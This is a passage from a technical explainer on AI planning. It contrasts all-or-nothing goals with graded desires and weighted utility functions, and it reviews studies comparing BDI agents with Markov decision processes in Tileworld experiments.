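Rens and Moodley give a similar example of an agent that wants to watch a film, eat a snack and go home. It isn't allowed to eat in the cinema, so it watches the film first. Its desire level for going home rises during the film, but the snack takes precedence because it is already an intention. If somebody steals the agent's wallet, it drops the intention to eat the snack, but its desire level for the snack stays high, so it will probably plan to eat once it gets home.

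### Partial satisfaction

The three desires so far are all-or-nothing, but a shorter visit to the coast would still be worth something. Suppose that an early train back gives Ana half a day by the sea, which satisfies her desire for the trip to 0.7, and leaves her evening free for the film. The day is then worth

0.7 × 10 + 6 = 13,

which beats lunch and the film. A program that counts only a full day as achieving the trip will value this plan at 6 and reject it.

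The designer could let half a day count as a trip, but the program would then value the plan at 16. If half a day satisfied Ana's desire only to degree 0.5, the plan would be worth only 11, and the program would wrongly rank it above lunch and the film. Whatever cutoff the designer chooses, the program treats everything on the same side of it as equally good.

The problem is worse when no plan achieves the goal, because a planner with all-or-nothing goals then has no basis for ranking one failure above another. Ana's program would treat arriving at the cinema five minutes late as no better than staying at home.

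### Goals as preferences with other things equal

In *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, Wellman and Doyle (1991) work out how much a set of goals implies about which outcomes are better. They first reject the simplest interpretation, that every outcome that achieves a goal is better than every outcome that does not. Their example is a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. It might spend a very long time getting them, find that they are poor ones, or slip on a peel, so many outcomes with bananas are worse than many without.

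They propose instead that a goal is a condition that the agent prefers to its opposite when other things are equal. To test whether γ is a goal, fix everything else about the outcome, written β, and compare the outcome that has γ with the one that lacks it. Then γ is a goal if

*(γ, β) is at least as good as (not γ, β)*

for every β that allows both. For example, lunch is one of Ana's goals because it adds 6 to her day whether or not she sees the film. The trip is also a goal. Since it excludes lunch and the film, the only outcome to compare it with is an empty Saturday, and the trip is better.

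Some conditions that people pursue fail this test. A person would rather wear a raincoat in the rain but would rather not wear one indoors, so neither wearing a raincoat nor going without one is a goal. Wellman and Doyle suggest that the designer could write the exception into the goal, so that it becomes "I am not in the rain, or I am wearing a raincoat", make the goal apply only in the rain, or replace it with the more basic goal of being dry.

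On this interpretation, a set of goals ranks only some pairs of outcomes. An outcome is at least as good as another if it achieves every goal the other achieves and the two are alike in every respect the goals leave out. Lunch and the film together are therefore at least as good as the film alone, and the film is at least as good as an empty Saturday. But the goals don't determine whether the trip is better or worse than lunch and the film. Wellman and Doyle conclude that goals alone do not always determine a choice. A designer who wants a unique answer has to add information about how strong the competing preferences are.

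An agent that achieves a goal may still be no better off, because other things are often not equal. Ana might reach the coast but come home with a bad cold.

#### A logic of relative desire

Doyle, Shoham and Wellman (1991), in *A Logic of Relative Desire*, turn this idea into a logic and prove what happens without the condition that other things are equal. Suppose that any Saturday with lunch is at least as good as any Saturday without it, and that the same is true of the film. Now compare a Saturday with only lunch to one with only the film:

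1. The first has lunch and the second does not, so the first is at least as good.
2. The second has the film and the first does not, so the second is at least as good.
3. The two are therefore equally good.

This conclusion holds even if Ana cares far more about lunch. Doyle and colleagues prove that, for any number of logically independent desires, this absolute interpretation allows at most three levels of value: satisfying all of the desires, some of them, or none. An agent with ten desires would be indifferent between satisfying nine and satisfying one.

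Doyle and colleagues' definition of desire compares only outcomes that are alike in other respects, so it does not force partial successes to be equally good. A set of desires then implies that an outcome is at least as good as one that differs from it only in satisfying fewer of them. They prove that nothing more follows if the desires concern separate matters, so any other pair of outcomes could be ranked in either order.

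However, the logic can express comparisons between desires. For example, it can express that Ana desires the trip over lunch, which means that she likes a Saturday with the trip and no lunch at least as much as one with lunch and no trip, other things being equal. It can also express that she desires lunch and the film together over the trip. This second comparison settles her choice without assigning numbers to her desires, but it doesn't follow from her ranking of the three desires, so someone has to add it separately. Ten desires have 1,023 combinations of one or more to rank, but if the desires are additive, ten weights determine the whole ranking.

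The logic also shows that planners can go wrong when they split goals into parts. Dr Gent, for example, wanted a plane ticket and a hotel room together. He might prefer having neither to having only the ticket, and having only the ticket to having only the room. By Doyle and colleagues' definition, he then desires the pair but does not desire either item. A planner that treated the ticket and the room as separate goals might book the ticket when no room was left, leaving him worse off than if it had done nothing.

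### Utility functions built from goals

Haddawy and Hanks keep goals but attach degrees to them. They surveyed three planning conferences from 1992 to 1996 and found 67 papers that presented a planning algorithm and defined success clearly enough to classify. Of these, 55 treated goals as all-or-nothing, and eight used extended goals of the kind Haddawy and Hanks propose.

In the simplest version of their model, the utility of an outcome is a weighted sum,

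*U = k₁U₁ + k₂U₂ + … + kₙUₙ + kᵣUᵣ*.

Each of *U₁* to *Uₙ* measures how well the outcome satisfies one goal, each *k* is a weight, and *Uᵣ* covers resources such as fuel and money. The calculation for Ana's half-day trip has this form but omits resources.

A goal may have intermediate levels even if its content is not numerical. In one example, the goal is to have block B on top of a red block by noon. The level is 0 if B is not on anything, 0.7 if it is on something that is not red, and 1 if it is on something red. Making the lower block red without putting B on it does not raise the level.

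Deadlines can have degrees too. Haddawy and Hanks suppose that a truck should deliver four tons of tomatoes to a warehouse in 240 minutes, and that deliveries lose their value gradually until they are worthless after 280. They compare two plans that deliver only two tons:

| | At the deadline | One ton at the deadline, one a minute later | Both tons a minute later | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
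| Plan 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.970 |
| Plan 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.961 |

The first plan is slightly better because its tomatoes tend to arrive earlier. With an all-or-nothing goal of delivering four tons on time, both plans would count as failures.

Adding up utilities assumes that satisfying one desire doesn't change the value of satisfying another, which can also be tested on Ana. Suppose one coin toss gives her both lunch and the film on heads and neither on tails, while another gives her lunch on heads and the film on tails. If her desires are additive, both tosses are worth 6 and she does not mind which she gets. But if she finds two outings in one day tiring, she will prefer the second toss. Lunch and the film together might then be worth only 9, which makes the trip the better choice at 10. A program that added the weights of her desires would wrongly choose lunch and the film, even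 if each weight were accurate.

Haddawy and Hanks deal with such interactions by combining the desires into one goal. For example, a truck that must be loaded and fuelled by seven o'clock is useless if only one of these is done, so they give the pair a single utility function. This reduces the number of preferences a person has to state, but the designer still has to find out which desires interact.

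### When a goal set is enough

Sometimes the missing degrees would not have changed the agent's choice. The simplest case is when the agent can certainly satisfy all of its desires together. If the trip were not an option, Ana's program could adopt lunch and the film as goals, and it would make no difference whether the film was worth 6 to her or 0.6. But this holds only if the list of desires is complete. If Ana also wants to save money, and two outings would use up her budget, she cannot satisfy everything she wants.

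A program can also do without degrees when one option satisfies every desire that another does, satisfies at least one more, and is no worse in other respects. In a fuller version of the tomato example, a closed truck can take a mountain road, which takes 60 minutes and two gallons of fuel, or a valley road, which takes 70 minutes and three gallons. The load arrives the same either way, so anyone who prefers early deliveries and low fuel consumption should choose the mountain road, however much these matter to them. Haddawy and Hanks removed inferior options of this kind and reduced 41 possible plans to 13 without using the exact utility function, but they needed numbers to choose among the 13.

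A goal set can be enough for decisions under risk if only two levels of value matter. Suppose Ana has to catch the last train home and cares about nothing else that evening. The plan most likely to get her onto the train also has the highest expected utility, because Haddawy and Hanks's condition holds. That condition holds less often than it might seem. Wellman and Doyle point out that even a chess player may care about draws and about how important a game is within a match.

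Finally, an order can replace the weights if each weight exceeds the sum of all lower ones and there is no risk. Suppose the trip is worth 14, lunch 6 and the film 5, so the trip is worth more than lunch and the film together. Taking the strongest desire first then always gives the best set, because satisfying every weaker desire can't make up for leaving out a stronger one that the agent could have satisfied. The agent still has to keep the order so that it can choose again if the trip becomes impossible.

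Risk changes this result. If the trip has only a 0.5 chance of going ahead, its expected value is 7, while lunch and the film are worth 11 for certain, but the trip still ranks higher in the order.

Some planners use a strict order under risk anyway. In *GUBS*, Freire and Delgado describe a "dual criterion" that compares plans first by their probability of reaching the goal and only then by cost. Suppose one plan succeeds with probability 0.91 and costs 1,000 euros, while another succeeds with probability 0.90 and costs 10. The dual criterion selects the first, which makes sense only if an extra 0.01 chance of success is worth at least 990 euros.

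### The case for dropping the degrees

A designer may prefer a goal set even though it loses information. Planning with goals takes less computation, numbers for the strength of desires are often missing, and an agent that kept recalculating might never finish what it started.

The first argument has a sound basis. A planner with an explicit goal can work backwards, looking for actions that achieve the goal and then for ways to make those actions possible. It can stop as soon as it finds a plan that works. A planner that can only compare two complete outcomes has to generate whole plans and test them. Wellman and Doyle therefore regard goals as a useful approximation to an agent's preferences.

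But these savings come from knowing what the agent is trying to achieve, and a program can store weights along with that information. *Utility-Directed Planning* argues that a planner can find optimal plans efficiently with utility models considerably richer than simple goals. Haddawy and Hanks describe two programs that support this claim. Both estimate the highest and lowest values an unfinished plan could have, and discard the plan if its highest is below a rival's lowest.

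One of these programs, PYRRHUS, assumes that the effects of actions are certain. Its designers tested it on versions of 13 cargo-delivery problems with various deadlines, resource costs and weights. Rules for guiding a search towards a goal also helped it find the best plan, and they generally sped up this search more than they did a search for any successful plan. Finding the best plan was easier than finding a plan that merely reached the goal when deadlines were early, and harder when they were late.

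The other program, DRIPS, handles uncertainty. In the tomato problem, it calculated expected utilities for only 12 of the 41 plans and could ignore the rest. In a medical problem with more than 6,000 plans, it ruled out 89 percent without examining them individually. These results show that planning with graded goals can be practical, though the problems had a structure that suited the method.

The argument from missing numbers is also weaker than it seems, because rough estimates may be enough. If Ana values the trip at between 8 and 11, and lunch and the film at between 6 and 8 each, she should choose lunch and the film, which together are worth at least 12. If the ranges for the trip and the pair overlap, a program can ask her about that choice. A goal set does not avoid uncertain values, because someone still has to decide which desires to admit.

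Agents need stable plans, which is a reason to store intentions separately, as Rao and Georgeff's agents do, but not a reason to discard degrees of desire. An agent can use those degrees to judge when reconsidering a plan is worth the effort, as in the case of Rosie the repair robot.

The best reason to use goals may be that they organise an agent's activities. Rens and Moodley note that a planner may represent a robot's aversion to damp places as a reward, but nobody would call avoiding damp the robot's task. A BDI agent can switch between tasks, but it can avoid damp places while collecting gas only if the designer combines this preference with each of its goals. This is an argument for giving an agent both tasks and graded preferences.

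### BDI agents compared with Markov decision processes

If dropping degrees of desire saves enough computation, a BDI agent might outperform a program that tries to calculate the best action. Researchers have compared BDI agents with Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP specifies the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a numerical reward for each action in each state. Its solution is a policy, which assigns an action to every state. This approach is a form of what Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999) call decision-theoretic planning, which aims for high expected utility instead of guaranteeing that particular goals are reached.

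In *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, Simari and Parsons compared the two approaches in a simplified Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and disappear at random. The agent could move in eight directions, always knew its position, and scored whenever it reached a hole. The BDI agent planned a route to one hole at a time.

A full MDP for this grid has to cover every position of the agent and every arrangement of holes. If each side has *n* squares, there are *n*² × 2^(*n*²) states:

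| Grid | Number of states |
|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 4,608 |
| 4 × 4 | 1,048,576 |
| 5 × 5 | 838,860,800 |
| 7 × 7 | about 10¹⁶ |
| 10 × 10 | about 10³² |

Simari and Parsons could not solve the MDP exactly on grids larger than four or five squares on a side, so they tried several approximations. Some tracked only the one, two or three holes nearest to the agent, and some of these also included a measure of how many other holes were close to the tracked ones. Another combined the solutions for four overlapping 4 × 4 grids into a 7 × 7 window that moved with the agent. They varied how quickly holes appeared and disappeared, ran each agent 20 times at each rate, and measured the share of holes it reached.

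On a 7 × 7 grid, the best approximation, which tracked the three nearest holes, outperformed the BDI agent even when the BDI agent could replan without losing any time. On a 20 × 20 grid, the BDI agent lost time whenever it replanned but still did much better than the MDP approximations when the grid changed slowly, and it never did worse. When holes disappeared very quickly, the agents' results were close. In a later book, *Markov Decision Processes and the Belief-Desire-Intention Model*, Simari and Parsons again report that the MDP does consistently better in small worlds but not in large ones where it has no exact solution.

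In the larger test, the BDI agent had an important advantage because it could see all 400 squares, while the approximate MDP agent's moving window covered at most 49. The MDP agent may therefore have missed distant holes because they were outside its window. The limited view is a drawback of a method that scales badly, but it doesn't show that ignoring the value of outcomes is harmless. Simari and Parsons describe their approximations as somewhat crude and their conclusions as tentative.

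More importantly, the score hardly tested graded desires, because every hole counted equally. An agent could do well by reaching as many holes as possible, and it never had to choose between one hole worth 10 and two worth 6 each. The experiment did include one kind of trade-off, since an agent choosing between two equally near holes should usually head for the one with several others around it. A BDI agent that plans for one hole at a time may miss this, which could explain part of its disadvantage on the small grid.

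Simari and Parsons (2006), in *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*, followed the experiment with a theoretical comparison. They proved that a BDI agent's plans agree with an optimal policy if the agent always selects the intention with the highest expected utility and then the best plan for it, provided that both methods break ties in the same way. BDI agents therefore need not make inferior choices, but they usually choose an intention before working out how to achieve it, so they do not yet know what success will require or how likely it is.

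Suppose one hole is worth 10 and another 6. An agent that compares only these values will choose the first. If it then finds that it has only a 0.5 chance of reaching that hole in time, and that it could certainly have reached the other, it has chosen an expected value of 5 over one of 6. Storing the values did not prevent this mistake, because the agent also needed the probabilities before it chose.

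Simari and Parsons also show how to turn a BDI agent's plans into a policy. They assign rising values, such as 1, 2 and 3, to the states along a plan, so that the agent moves towards its end. A standard MDP method then calculates values for the other states, which guide the agent back if it strays. The values along the plan depend partly on each state's position, so a 3 at the end does not mean that the agent wants that state three times as much as the first. The procedure also multiplies these values by the plan's utility, which a plain goal set does not include.

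In this comparison, Simari and Parsons set aside the BDI agent's desires and the MDP's rewards, because each serves only to determine what the agent will do. This is reasonable once the agent has a complete policy for a world that stays the same. They acknowledge that the policy may no longer be valid if the agent changes its intention. The agent would then need its desires to deliberate again.

An experimenter could measure what a goal set loses by giving the holes different values and running two versions of the same BDI agent, one with the values and one without. Both versions should see the same squares and have the same time to plan. Grids in which one valuable hole competes with several lesser ones would test the trade-off in Ana's Saturday. Holes that sometimes vanish before the agent arrives would test how well the agent weighs risk.
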